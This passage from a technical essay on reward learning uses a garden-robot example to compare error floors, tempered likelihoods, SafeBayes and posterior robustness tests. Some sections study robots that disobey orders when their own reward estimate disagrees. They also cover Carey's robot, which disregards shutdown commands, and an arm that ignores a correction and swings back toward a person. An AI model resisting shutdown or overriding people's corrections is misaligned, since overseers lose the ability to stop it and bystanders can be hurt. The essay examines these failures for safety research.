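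Such a test doesn't identify the cause, since a week of distraction could also produce a run of crossings. It also tends to be lenient, because the system fits and tests the model on the same data. If the robot has observed only seven days, all of them wet, the shortcut hypothesis passes every test of this kind, because it predicts exactly what the robot has seen.

### Orders that no reward explains

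*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a check for robots that receive direct orders. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders the robot to take one of several actions. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's reward weights, and may take a different action that scores better under its estimate of those weights.

If the model is right, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys, because it corrects the person's mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger the eventual advantage. But in simulations, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than the purely obedient one.

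The check uses the robot's response to a single order. Suppose the robot acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward weights that make this order most probable. If any weights make the ordered action the best one, the estimate will too, and the robot will obey. (The proof needs an upper limit on the size of the weights, but the limit can be very large.) So if the robot would disobey, no reward in its hypothesis space makes the ordered action optimal.

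Suppose the garden robot knows only how long each route is: 20 metres across the grass, 30 by the path and 40 behind the shed. The owner orders it to take the path. A robot that thinks she prefers short routes would cross the grass, and one that thinks she prefers long routes would go behind the shed. No weight on length alone makes the path the best choice, so her order shows that she cares about something besides length.

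The robot obeys each of its first B orders. For each one, it also computes whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it received. If the proportion it would have obeyed is below 1 − ε, it concludes that its features are probably incomplete and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and no worse when no features were missing.

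The check has an advantage over the β threshold because it does not depend on the assumed β. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β only rescales the maximum-likelihood weights, so the robot still chooses the same action. This is not true of a system that averages over a posterior, because β determines how quickly the data outweigh the prior.

But the check becomes less effective as the number of features grows. With one feature, only the two of ten actions that score highest and lowest on it can be best, so an order to take any of the other eight exposes the problem. With nine or more features, ten randomly generated actions form the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. Each corner is best under some set of weights, so every order has an explanation. The standard set-up of Milli and colleagues has ten actions and ten features, so a robot that lacks only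 one feature still has nine and always passes the check.

This check also cannot detect errors in how the robot represents actions. In Carey's counterexample, a robot confuses a good action with a bad one and so passes its trial period perfectly. He adds that a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction when the others occur.

### What to do after a flag

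When no hypothesis explains what a person is doing, the robot can ask, as Bobu and colleagues recommend for tasks that people and robots do together. But the usual questions won't help. If the garden robot asks whether the owner would rather spare the grass or save time, her answer only helps it choose between two hypotheses that have already failed. The robot needs to ask an open question, such as why she went behind the shed. It also can't calculate how useful the answer would be, because its model contains no hypothesis about the cat. A designer has to decide in advance how many interruptions a flag justifies, and someone has to turn the answer into a feature that the robot can measure.

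Discarding the input takes less effort. When a robot receives occasional corrections during a task, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could dismiss the ones it can't explain and carry on. This prevents the robot from learning something false, but it loses whatever those corrections revealed about features it does know.

Ignoring corrections that the robot can't explain can also be dangerous. In their experiments, the arm gave way when someone pushed it, then returned to its planned motion if it learned nothing from the push. If someone pushes the arm away from her face and the robot has no feature for the distance to people, it can't explain the correction, so it ignores it and swings back towards her. The corrections that the robot is least able to explain may include some of the most important ones, because a designer who left out a hazard also left out what the robot needs to explain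 why people react to it.

A robot can avoid this by separating what it learns from what it does. It can leave the reward posterior unchanged and still stop or keep its distance until someone tells it to continue. A stop command should work even if no hypothesis explains it. Otherwise the robot fails in the same way as Carey's robot with the flipped sign, which disregarded shutdown commands.

After discarding the input, the robot has only its prior. In the lawn example, even odds give it a strong reason to ask before driving across, because 4 units are at stake and a truthful answer is worth 2. If it had started at 99% for the shortcut hypothesis, an answer would be worth only 0.04 units, less than the usual penalty of 0.1 for asking, and it would drive across without asking. A prior that reflects real knowledge may justify this. But a flag is also evidence that the prior omitted something,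 so the robot should not stay as certain as it was before the flag.

Milli and colleagues have their robot obey its owner instead. This suits a robot whose owner is present and gives explicit orders, but the robot will repeat her mistakes, and it still has to decide what to do when she gives no order.

None of these responses gives the robot the missing hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could switch to a larger hypothesis space when β is low under every hypothesis, though this would require more data and computation. The simulations by Milli and colleagues suggest that extra features do less harm than missing ones. But if the robot invents a hypothesis to fit its latest surprising observation, it may replace one premature conclusion with another. Suppose it adds the hypothesis that the owner enjoys the detour, with the detour scored at 4 and the other routes at 0. At β = 1,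 a single detour favours this hypothesis over the lawn hypothesis by 55 to 1, even though she went only to feed the cat. Giving new hypotheses a low starting probability would reduce this risk, as would testing them on later walks instead of the ones that prompted them.

### Targeted questions about known features

The problem is more tractable when the relevant feature is on the robot's list but the person's demonstrations conveyed it badly. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on the laptop and pay little attention to how close the cup comes to her. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that identifies such features from the demonstrations and asks for further teaching focused on them, though this relies on the same person who found them difficult to teach the first time.

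*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes instead that the robot show the person pairs of motions and ask which she prefers. The robot first sorts its features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, using their variance in the demonstrations and a language model's assessment of their relevance to the task. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, replaces the posterior with a flat prior for the poorly taught ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then picks the questions with the highest expected information gain, which now mostly concern the poorly taught features.

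Resetting to the flat prior can reverse a premature collapse in the robot's beliefs. Suppose the owner crossed the lawn while reading her phone, which left odds of 55 to 1 against the lawn hypothesis. If the robot then shows her both routes and she picks the path, and this is equally strong evidence for the lawn hypothesis, the odds only return to even. But if the robot first recognises that her walk was a poor guide to her feelings about grass and resets the odds to even, the same choice raises the probability of the lawn hypothesis to 98%.

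In simulations of a robot arm near a stove or a laptop, the new prior improved average reward over standard preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations had reflected neither the distance to a person nor whether the utensil pointed at her.

The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on. Its human model then uses a separate β for each feature, with a positive value for those it named and 0 for the others, as if they had no influence on her answer. In simulation, this helped at first. When only one feature was in doubt, however, performance later declined because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest.

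Setting β to 0 for the other features also assumes that people follow the instruction completely. In a study with 12 participants, one preferred to balance the features and another was unsure how much to prioritise the feature the robot had named. If someone rejects a motion because it passes over the laptop, a robot that assumes she ignored the laptop will attribute her choice to the wrong feature.

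Even so, both the new prior and the explanations improved the learned reward in that study (p < 0.001 for each), and the two together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants found the questions easier with explanations, but did not significantly prefer having them when ranking the methods. The comparison with new demonstrations relies on a different group of 12 people from the earlier project. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the physical demand of demonstrating at 31.7 on average, against 3.8 for answering questions. Overall workload was 24.2 for demonstrating and 17.4 for answering questions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

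Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct division of features, so their study did not test whether it could find the gaps itself. They note that mistakes in dividing the features carry over into the prior. If the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discards good evidence and needs extra questions to recover it. The method also takes the list of candidate features as given. It could help the garden robot ask about grass, but not about wet feet unless a designer had already thought of rain.

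## Limiting the weight of evidence with error floors and tempered likelihoods

A designer can limit how far one choice moves the robot's reward posterior, even if the robot has no hypothesis about wet feet. An error floor treats a fixed share of choices as random, which caps the likelihood ratio from any one choice. A tempered likelihood multiplies every log-likelihood by the same factor below one. The designer can use either method without knowing what is wrong with the human model, but both work much better against occasional slips than against habits.

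### Assuming that some choices are random

With an error floor ε, the probability that the person picks option c becomes

(1 − ε) P(c | r, β) + ε / n

where n is the number of options. With two options and ε = 10%, every option has a probability between 5% and 95%, so no single choice can have an evidence ratio above 19. On the lawn, with 4 units at stake and β = 1, the ratio for one crossing falls from 55 to 14. The lawn hypothesis keeps a probability of 6.6% instead of 1.8%, which is enough for the robot to ask before driving across. At β = 3 the ratio falls from about 163,000 to 19, and the robot still asks. For a single observation, the floor makes a bad choice of β far less harmful.

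Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this error floor in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking contractors which of two one- to two-second clips showed better behaviour. Their reward model assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random. They reasoned that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward.

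A floor therefore suits the owner who wanders onto the grass on 2% of her walks because she is reading her phone. With ε = 4% and β = 3, a crossing has an evidence ratio of 49 whether 4 or 12 units are at stake, which is the correct figure for her. (With 1 unit at stake the ratio is 14, because β = 3 then predicts ordinary errors as well.)

The floor also speeds up recovery. At β = 1 without a floor, it takes twelve correct choices with 1 unit at stake to offset one mistaken crossing of the reseeded lawn, where 12 units were at stake. With a 10% floor, it takes four.

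In a neural reward model, the floor reduces the effect of a surprising label on training. Suppose an annotator prefers a clip that the model scores 4 units below the other. Without a floor, the gradient that pushes the two scores towards agreement with the label is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. With a 10% floor, it is 0.24, and it falls below 0.001 if the gap is 10 units. A careless click can therefore do little damage, but if the reward model is badly wrong about an important comparison, the label that could correct it will also have almost no effect.

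### Choosing the size of the floor

Christiano and colleagues don't explain why they set the share of random answers at 10%. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) noted this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and fitted the share to data instead. Their participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. The researchers added the random share to three models of how people compare clips and tested them on 1,812 preferences. They were surprised to find that it didn't change any model's average test loss, to three decimal places.

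However, they had already removed many of the people who might have needed a floor. Of 143 participants, they excluded 58 who failed a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the vehicle hit a sheep. A floor allows for this kind of error. The result suggests that a floor adds little after strict filtering, but it is much weaker evidence about unfiltered behaviour. An average loss can also hide a large effect on the few choices that contradict a high-stakes hypothesis.

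A designer can measure ε with questions that have obvious answers. With 12 units at stake and β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts a wrong answer about 6 times in a million, so almost every error must come from the random share. If the owner answers 60 such questions correctly, her error rate is below about 5% at 95% confidence, so ε is below about 10%. As with β, she may be less attentive in the garden than in a test, which would make ε higher there.

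### What a floor does not cap

The floor caps the evidence from each choice separately, so the evidence still accumulates. After two crossings at β = 1 with a 10% floor, the odds against the lawn hypothesis are about 200 to 1 and the robot stops asking. After three crossings, they are about 2,800 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 for the robot that averaged over three values of β. The averaging robot could infer that the owner is careless in general, whereas the robot with the floor treats each crossing as a separate accident. The floor's advantage is that its protection doesn't weaken as the owner builds a record of good choices.

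A long list of options also weakens the cap. Its general form is

1 + n (1 − ε) / ε

which gives 19 for two options but about 13,500 for a demonstration that the robot compares with 1,500 other motions. The random share is spread so thinly over the alternatives that any particular one remains very improbable. A designer can avoid this by applying the floor to the decision that matters, such as whether to cross at all, and then modelling the exact line across the grass separately.

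Dividing behaviour into steps causes similar trouble. Suppose the lawn is twelve steps wide, with 1 unit at stake at each step. If the designer adds a 10% floor to every step, the evidence ratio for the whole crossing is about 41,000 at β = 1. If the owner made only one decision, a single floor for the whole crossing is more realistic, and it would keep the ratio below 19.

### Tempered likelihoods

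Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

P_η(r | c) ∝ P(r) P(c | r, β)^η

At η = 1 the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 the robot keeps its prior whatever it sees. Statisticians call η the learning rate. Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies its logarithm by η, so at η = 0.25 four identical observations count as much as one does at η = 1, and the lawn ratio falls from 55 to 2.7.

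The table compares evidence ratios against the lawn hypothesis at β = 1.

| Method | One crossing, 4 units at stake | One crossing, 12 units | Five crossings, 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 55 | 163,000 | 485 million |
| 10% error floor | 14 | 19 | 560,000 |
| Tempering, η = 0.25 | 2.7 | 20 | 148 |
| Both | 1.9 | 2.1 | 27 |

Tempering handles the repeated crossings better, but it doesn't cap the evidence from a single choice. With 100 units at stake, one tempered crossing still gives odds of about 72 billion to 1, while the error floor limits them to 19 to 1. A designer who worries about both rare, high-stakes slips and runs of related choices has a reason to combine the two.

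Tempering weakens good evidence as much as bad. Suppose the robot begins with a probability of only 1% for the lawn hypothesis, and the owner does want to spare the grass. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, two walks along the path make the hypothesis more probable than not. At η = 0.25, it takes five. Tempering therefore keeps the robot closer to its prior, and if the prior gives too little weight to the lawn, the robot will take longer to correct it.

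A fixed η also can't stop a consistent bias. If the owner crosses every day out of habit, the robot still reaches any given level of confidence in the shortcut hypothesis, but it takes 1/η times as many crossings. With a finite list of hypotheses, the robot eventually favors the same one as under ordinary Bayes, because multiplying every log-likelihood by η doesn't change their order. In the flooded path example, seven wet days at η = 0.25 give odds of about 1,100 to 1 against the lawn hypothesis instead of 1.4 trillion to 1, but with either odds the robot drives across the lawn until the path dries out.

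### How tempering differs from lowering β

On the two-route lawn with symmetrical stakes, tempering with η = 0.25 has the same effect on the odds as lowering β from 1 to 0.25. With three options, the two methods have different effects. Suppose there is a path on each side of the lawn. Under the shortcut hypothesis, crossing scores 4 and both paths score 0. Under the lawn hypothesis, crossing scores 0 and both paths score 4. At β = 1, a crossing has an evidence ratio of 106. Tempering with η = 0.25 reduces it to 3.2, whereas lowering β to 0.25 reduces it to 3.7.

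The difference arises because lowering β changes what each hypothesis predicts. Under every hypothesis, the owner is now expected to make more mistakes, so the robot has to recompute the probability of every option, including those she didn't take. Tempering keeps these predictions the same and only reduces how much her choice counts as evidence.

Tempering is exactly right when the robot has counted the same evidence several times. If the owner chooses to cross on Monday and keeps to that route until Friday, tempering with η = 0.2 gives odds of 106 to 1 with the two paths, the same as for a single decision. Lowering β to 0.2 instead gives 195 to 1.

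Lowering β can reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose ten routes lead to the gate. Under one hypothesis, the best route scores 4, the one the owner takes scores 3 and the rest score 0. Under another, she doesn't care which route she takes. At β = 3, her choice counts 2.1 to 1 against the first hypothesis, because someone that careful would rarely miss the best route. Tempering with η = 0.25 reduces this to 1.2 to 1 against, while lowering β to 0.75 makes it 2.5 to 1 in favour. If she is less careful than the robot assumed, the reversal is correct, and tempering would leave the evidence pointing the wrong way.

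The methods also differ when the inferred rewards can be arbitrarily large. A learner that assumes a lower β can then compensate by inferring larger rewards, as the rescaling result of Villin and colleagues implies. Tempering widens the posterior without changing the best-fitting reward. It therefore doesn't help a system that keeps only that reward. If developers train a reward model by maximum likelihood, tempering would not change the optimum unless they also used a prior or a penalty on large weights.

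Tempering has an advantage over lowering β when the robot has to decide whether to wait for the owner's approval. In the off-switch example, lowering β to 0.25 also made the robot trust her veto less. Suppose the robot instead keeps β = 1 and tempers the evidence from the crossings with η = 0.25. After two crossings, the lawn hypothesis has a probability of 12%, and the robot expects her to decide wrongly only 1.8% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.40 units more than driving across, whereas at β = 0.25 it was worth 0.60 less. But if she pays no more attention when she gives an order than when she walks to the gate, the robot overrates her veto.

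### Why a power of the likelihood can make sense

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) gives a principled justification for raising a likelihood to a power, which can otherwise look like an ad hoc fix for a bad model. The framework starts from a loss function, which measures how badly each hypothesis fits an observation, and doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. The updated beliefs should minimise the sum of the expected loss on the new observation and a penalty for moving away from the prior.

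They add a condition of coherence, under which updating on two observations one after the other has to give the same result as updating on both together. They prove that the penalty must then be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior. The beliefs that minimise the sum are

P(r | c) ∝ P(r) exp(−ℓ(r, c))

where ℓ is the loss. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. If it is η times that amount, the result is the tempered posterior.

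Bissiri and colleagues say that the ordinary logarithmic loss is the only appropriate one when the model is known to be right. When the model is only a stand-in, the scale of the loss is not fixed. Wu and Martin (2020) explain why in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. The inference targets the hypothesis with the lowest expected loss, and doubling or halving the loss doesn't change which hypothesis that is. The target therefore can't determine η, so the designer needs another basis for choosing it.

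For reward learning, the weak point of this justification is that it targets the hypothesis with the lowest expected loss, which is the one that best predicts what the owner does. If she crosses the grass every day out of habit, the shortcut hypothesis predicts her best, even though she would rather spare it. Generalised updating gives the robot coherent beliefs about which hypothesis predicts her best, but the claim that this hypothesis also describes what she wants needs a separate argument.

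The statisticians Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson (2019) arrived at a similar formula by a different route, which they call coarsening. Ordinary Bayes asks how probable the exact data are under each hypothesis. A coarsened posterior asks how probable it is that the hypothesis would generate data close to those observed. If closeness means relative entropy and the permitted distance has an exponential distribution, the answer for n independent observations is approximately a tempered posterior with

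η = α / (α + n)

where a larger α expresses more trust in the model. Because η shrinks as observations accumulate, n observations never count for more than α of them would under ordinary Bayes.

This does limit the effect of a habit. With α = 1, any number of crossings together count for less than one crossing did before, so the odds against the lawn hypothesis stay below 55 to 1, and the robot keeps asking about the lawn through the tenth crossing. But the same limit applies if the owner takes the path every day for a year, so the robot's odds that she wants to spare the grass can never exceed 55 to 1. The formula is an approximation, so it is only a heuristic for a few walks. The changing η also breaks the coherence condition, so the robot must recompute its posterior from the whole record after each walk.

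### SafeBayes

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) tests SafeBayes, an algorithm that chooses η from the data.

1. List some candidate values of η. In their main experiments they used 1 and successively smaller values down to 1/256.
2. For each candidate, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the observations that came earlier.
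3. Score every hypothesis on the next observation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Average these scores, weighted by the tempered posterior.
4. Add up the averages over all the observations and choose the η with the lowest total. If several are tied, choose the largest.

Their regression experiment shows how a small error in a model can cause Bayes' rule to give misleading results. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus noise. On tails, they set both x and y to exactly zero. The best prediction is a flat line at zero, and the models were polynomials up to degree 50, which include that line. The models' only error was assuming the same noise level at every point.

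With 100 observations, about half of them noise-free, ordinary Bayes fitted a wavy curve and predicted badly. SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and stayed close to the correct flat line. Ordinary Bayes also did well without the noise-free points, although those points lie exactly on that line.

In the main experiments, only the first four of 50 or 100 candidate variables affected the outcome. Ordinary Bayes did very well when the noise assumption was correct, but when the assumption was wrong, its squared error was about three times that of the best available model until around 100 observations. It eventually recovered, though this took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. The extra variables hardly affected SafeBayes, which did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the noise assumption was correct.

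Something similar could plausibly happen in the garden. An owner may never make mistakes around flower beds but often make them around the lawn, while the robot assumes a single β for both. Her perfect choices around the flower beds would then distort what the robot infers from her choices around the lawn. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. Grünwald and van Ommen say that they chose their example to cause trouble, and that whether real data behave this way needs further study.

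Grünwald's 2012 proof that SafeBayes converges on the best hypothesis assumes a fixed limit on the likelihood ratio of any observation, which an error floor would provide. But the proof applies to an average of the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final posterior.

### Why SafeBayes does not prevent premature collapse

In the lawn example, SafeBayes gives no protection after the first crossing, when the robot needs it most. Every η leaves the prior unchanged before that crossing, so all candidate values of η have the same score after it. The algorithm then picks the largest, η = 1, which gives odds of 55 to 1 against the lawn hypothesis, the same as ordinary Bayes.

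If the owner crosses a second time, the algorithm picks η = 1, because the robot that had become most confident in the shortcut hypothesis predicted that crossing best. If she takes the path instead, the algorithm picks the smallest η on its list, but by then the evidence from the two walks has cancelled out anyway. After seven wet days in a row, the algorithm again picks η = 1.

More data don't necessarily help. Suppose the owner prefers the path but crosses on 27% of her walks. At β = 1, the robot would need η = 0.25 to weigh each walk correctly, but η = 1 has the lowest expected score of the candidates. The score averages over the robot's probabilities, so putting more probability on the hypothesis that is usually ahead lowers it. SafeBayes improves predictions when a large set of models predicts poorly, but it doesn't ensure that a hypothesis with a probability of 2% is true 2% of the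 time.

### Whether Bayes' rule can choose η, or β

A Bayesian would naturally treat η as another unknown and choose the value that makes the observed data most probable. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this isn't enough. In one experiment, it tended to select values of η close to 1 and didn't improve the predictions. In another, it was the best method when the noise assumption was correct but did very badly when the assumption was wrong.

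The Bayesian method averages the hypotheses' probabilities for the next observation and then takes the logarithm, while SafeBayes takes the logarithms before averaging. The results are nearly the same when the posterior is concentrated on similar hypotheses, but they can differ greatly when it is spread over different ones. A mixture of many wavy curves can make precise predictions at zero and vague ones elsewhere, which no single curve in the model can do. The mixture then predicts the probabilities of the data better than the best curve does, so the Bayesian score does not show that the individual curves are poor.

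The finding partly carries over to β. The noise variance in a regression plays much the same role as 1/β in the Boltzmann model, since both set how surprising a departure from the best prediction is. In one version of the experiment, fitting η by Bayesian inference amounted to learning the variance, and this also failed. Ordinary Bayes worked better in one set of experiments when the researchers fixed the variance well above its best-fitting value. For a robot, the equivalent would be to use a β below its best-fitting value.

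But the regression failures depend on a large and flexible set of models. A robot with two hypotheses has far fewer ways to form a misleading mixture. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β improved reward inference even when people had systematic biases. The danger is greater with a neural reward model or a long list of features. A designer could then compute both scores and treat a large gap between them as a sign that β fits the mixture better than it fits any reward in it.

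### Other ways of choosing η

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods. One, by Holmes and Walker, chooses η so that the expected information gained from the data matches what ordinary Bayes would gain if the model were right. Another, by Lyddon and colleagues, chooses η so that the spread of the posterior matches the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data.

The remaining method, by Syring and Martin, tunes η directly for calibration. It resamples the original data to create many new data sets and computes a 95% credible region (one that contains 95% of the posterior probability) for each. It checks how often these regions contain the best estimate from the original data. If they contain it less than 95% of the time, the method lowers η to widen them, and if more often, it raises η.

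In a simple test, the model assumes a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, but the true standard deviation is σ*. The correct η is (σ/σ*)², so a model that assumes half the true spread needs η = 0.25. All four methods worked when the error was mild. The table shows results for two harder problems at the most severe level of misspecification, with 400 observations. Coverage is the share of 95% regions that contained the right answer.

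| Method | Average η, linear regression | Coverage, linear regression | Coverage, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 24% |

In the linear regression, the noise varied with one of the predictors, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, and choosing η for calibration solved the problem. In the logistic regression, the assumed curve had the wrong shape, and no method came close to solving it. Coverage fell from about 74% with 100 observations to about 25% with 400, because the regions narrowed around the wrong value.

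The logistic result is more worrying for reward learning, because the Boltzmann model with two options is a logistic curve. If people's errors follow a different curve or are biased, changing η widens the posterior but leaves it centered on the wrong answer.

Wu and Martin solved the problem by replacing the likelihood. They were estimating a threshold of medical improvement above which patients tend to feel better, and their loss for each candidate threshold was the number of patients it misclassified. With Syring and Martin's method for choosing η, coverage at the most severe level rose to 96%, though the intervals were almost three times as long. With SafeBayes, coverage was only 62%.

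A robot could do something similar by counting how often each hypothesis favours a route that the owner didn't take. Each disagreement would multiply the odds against a hypothesis by exp(η), however much reward was at stake. On the two-route lawn, this is the same as assuming a constant error rate, and η = 2.9 corresponds to errors on 5% of walks. The robot would no longer treat a serious mistake as almost impossible. A habit would still mislead it, since the wrong hypothesis would have the fewest disagreements.

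None of these methods can choose η after a single crossing. Resampling one crossing only reproduces that crossing. For the first few observations, the designer has to choose η using information from outside the data, such as earlier owners whose preferences the designer already knows.

### When sharpening the posterior helps

Some research on neural networks supports the opposite adjustment. In the cold posterior effect, networks predict better when researchers raise the whole posterior to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1. This makes the posterior more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes. Wenzel and colleagues first reported the effect in image classification and similar tasks.

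van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found it in reinforcement learning too. They tested agents that keep a posterior over the long-run value of each action, using simplified Atari games and an exploration task called Deep Sea. Lower temperatures gave better results, even at T = 0, where only the most probable network remains. This was surprising, because an agent that underestimates its uncertainty should explore too little. They had also tuned the other settings to work well at T = 1.

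Researchers disagree about the cause. Proposed explanations include a bad prior over network weights, a bad likelihood and artificially enlarged training sets. Van der Vaart and colleagues found evidence for the first two. Trained networks had more extreme weights than the usual normal prior implies, and a prior with heavier tails improved performance. The agents' prediction errors also did not follow the normal distribution assumed in the likelihood.

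These results don't show that a robot should be more confident about what people want, because the agents in the experiments received their rewards directly and the researchers measured how well they scored. A cold posterior also sharpens the prior, while tempering the likelihood leaves it unchanged. Suppose the robot starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the lawn hypothesis and sees one crossing at β = 1. Ordinary Bayes gives odds of 6 to 1 against the hypothesis. A cold posterior with T = 0.25 gives about 1,350 to 1 against it, so it comes much closer to eliminating this cautious hypothesis.

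A wrong model can make a posterior too vague as well as too confident. If the robot assumes β = 0.25 for an owner whose true β is 1, the correct η on the two-route lawn is 4, which gives the evidence more weight. A designer who sets η below 1 by default is assuming that the human model underestimates error. That assumption may be reasonable when the robot could ruin a lawn and asking a question is little trouble, but the designer needs to justify it on those grounds.

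### Use in reward learning

Few methods appear to use tempered likelihoods directly to learn rewards from people, and support for them still comes mainly from regression experiments and worked examples. Recent methods generally give the human model full weight. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, uses the Boltzmann model for several kinds of feedback and multiplies the likelihoods of all the steps in a demonstration, as if each step were a new decision.

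The most similar method is the update that Bobu and colleagues use when someone pushes a robot arm. It works much like giving each correction its own η, close to 1 for a push the robot can explain and close to 0 for one it can't. A garden robot that could see the owner's phone might likewise ignore crossings she makes while reading and give the others full weight. That would avoid the main drawback of a single η, which weakens the evidence from her deliberate choices as much as the evidence from her lapses.

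A separate η for each kind of feedback would be simpler, but it would bring back some of the manual balancing that Baur and colleagues designed their method to avoid. Because a single noisy demonstration lowered their combined scores so much, giving demonstrations less weight is an obvious remedy to test.

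## Testing whether the reward posterior deserves its confidence

A reviewer deciding whether to accept the finished garden robot can't tell from the posterior alone whether its confidence is justified. The reviewer can test this by changing the robot's settings, removing observations, simulating people whose preferences are known, and simulating people who want something the robot can't represent. It makes sense to run the tests in that order because each takes more work than the one before.

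The first two tests need a record of behaviour. Suppose the robot uses β = 1 with no error floor and no tempering, and starts from even odds. It has seen the owner cross the newly reseeded lawn once, with 12 units at stake. It has also seen her pass a bare patch eight times, with 1 unit at stake each time, and she spared the grass on seven of them. The crossing subtracts 12 from the log odds of the lawn hypothesis and the eight smaller choices add a net 6, which leaves its probability at 0.25%. The new grass has since grown in, so 4 units are at stake again. At that stake the robot asks only if the hypothesis has a probability above 2.5%, so it drives across without asking.

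### Recomputing the posterior with other settings

The reviewer recomputes the posterior from the same record for a range of β, ε and η. The table gives the probability of the lawn hypothesis.

| β | As delivered | Tempered, η = 0.25 | 10% error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 41% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 18% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.0000015% | 1.1% | 99.998% |

The robot fails this test because, depending on the settings, it would drive across, ask first, or keep to the path without asking. A reviewer who varied only β and η would have missed the last possibility. With two options and no floor, changing β or η multiplies every log odds by the same factor, so it cannot change which hypothesis is ahead. Adding the floor can change the order because it shrinks the one large piece of evidence much more than the small ones.

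The range should come from calibration data. The result is acceptable if the decision changes only at values of β that those data rule out. If plausible values of β lead to different decisions, the designer should collect more calibration data or average over β. If the decision depends on ε, the designer needs a better estimate of how often the owner slips when a lot is at stake. If it depends on η, the designer should check whether the robot has counted one of the owner's decisions several times.

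*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) describes a milder version of this test, which raises the prior and the likelihood separately to powers close to 1 and measures how much the posterior moves. Such small changes are too weak a test for the lawn example. Setting η to 0.9 raises the probability of the lawn hypothesis only from 0.25% to 0.45%, and raising an even prior to any power leaves it unchanged. The paper warns that finding no sensitivity doesn't prove that a model is sound.

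Even the wide sweep does not detect a habit. If the owner has crossed the lawn on 20 walks, with 4 units at stake each time, the lawn hypothesis still gets only 1.2% when β = 0.25, η = 0.25 and a 10% floor are combined.

### Removing observations

Next, the reviewer deletes each observation in turn and recomputes the posterior.

| Observation removed | Lawn hypothesis, as delivered | Lawn hypothesis, 10% floor |
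|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 91% |
| The crossing | 99.75% | 99.5% |
| One of the seven careful steps | 0.09% | 82% |
| The one careless step | 0.7% | 96% |

As delivered, the robot bases its decision entirely on the crossing. Without the crossing, the odds are about 400 to 1 that the owner wants to spare the grass. With the floor, no single observation changes which hypothesis is most probable.

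Sometimes a single observation should be decisive. If the owner had stopped the robot at the edge of the grass and told it to keep off, that should settle the question. The test shows which observation to check, in this case by asking the owner about that walk. If nobody can check it, an error floor is the obvious remedy. Permanently deleting the observation would be worse, since the owner may have acted deliberately.

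Removing observations one at a time can miss the combined influence of two that support each other. If the owner had crossed the reseeded lawn twice, removing either crossing would leave the hypothesis at 0.25%, so neither would seem decisive. The problem is worse with the seven wet days. With 4 units at stake, removing any one day still leaves odds of 26 billion to 1 against the lawn hypothesis, but removing the whole week returns the robot to even odds. The reviewer should also remove groups of observations that might share a cause, such as everything from one week or one annotator. If the result depends on one group, the robot needs evidence from other conditions, or a model that treats the group as fewer decisions.

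With thousands of comparisons, nobody can try dropping every possible group. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) addresses this for leaderboards that rank language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices. It defines the top k places as robust at level α if removing a fraction α of the data can never change which models hold them. To look for a fraction that does change them, it treats each comparison's weight as continuous, so that estimating which comparisons matter most takes little computation. It then drops those, refits the model and checks whether the ranking actually changes. The same search would work on a reward model, although failing to find an influential group doesn't prove that none exists.

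### Why average accuracy is not enough

The two theorems by Hong and colleagues help designers judge whether these tests are unnecessary when the human model predicts people well on average.

According to the negative theorem, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the human model's error is tiny in every situation and under every reward, and the data contain only the person's most likely actions. In such cases, the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value.

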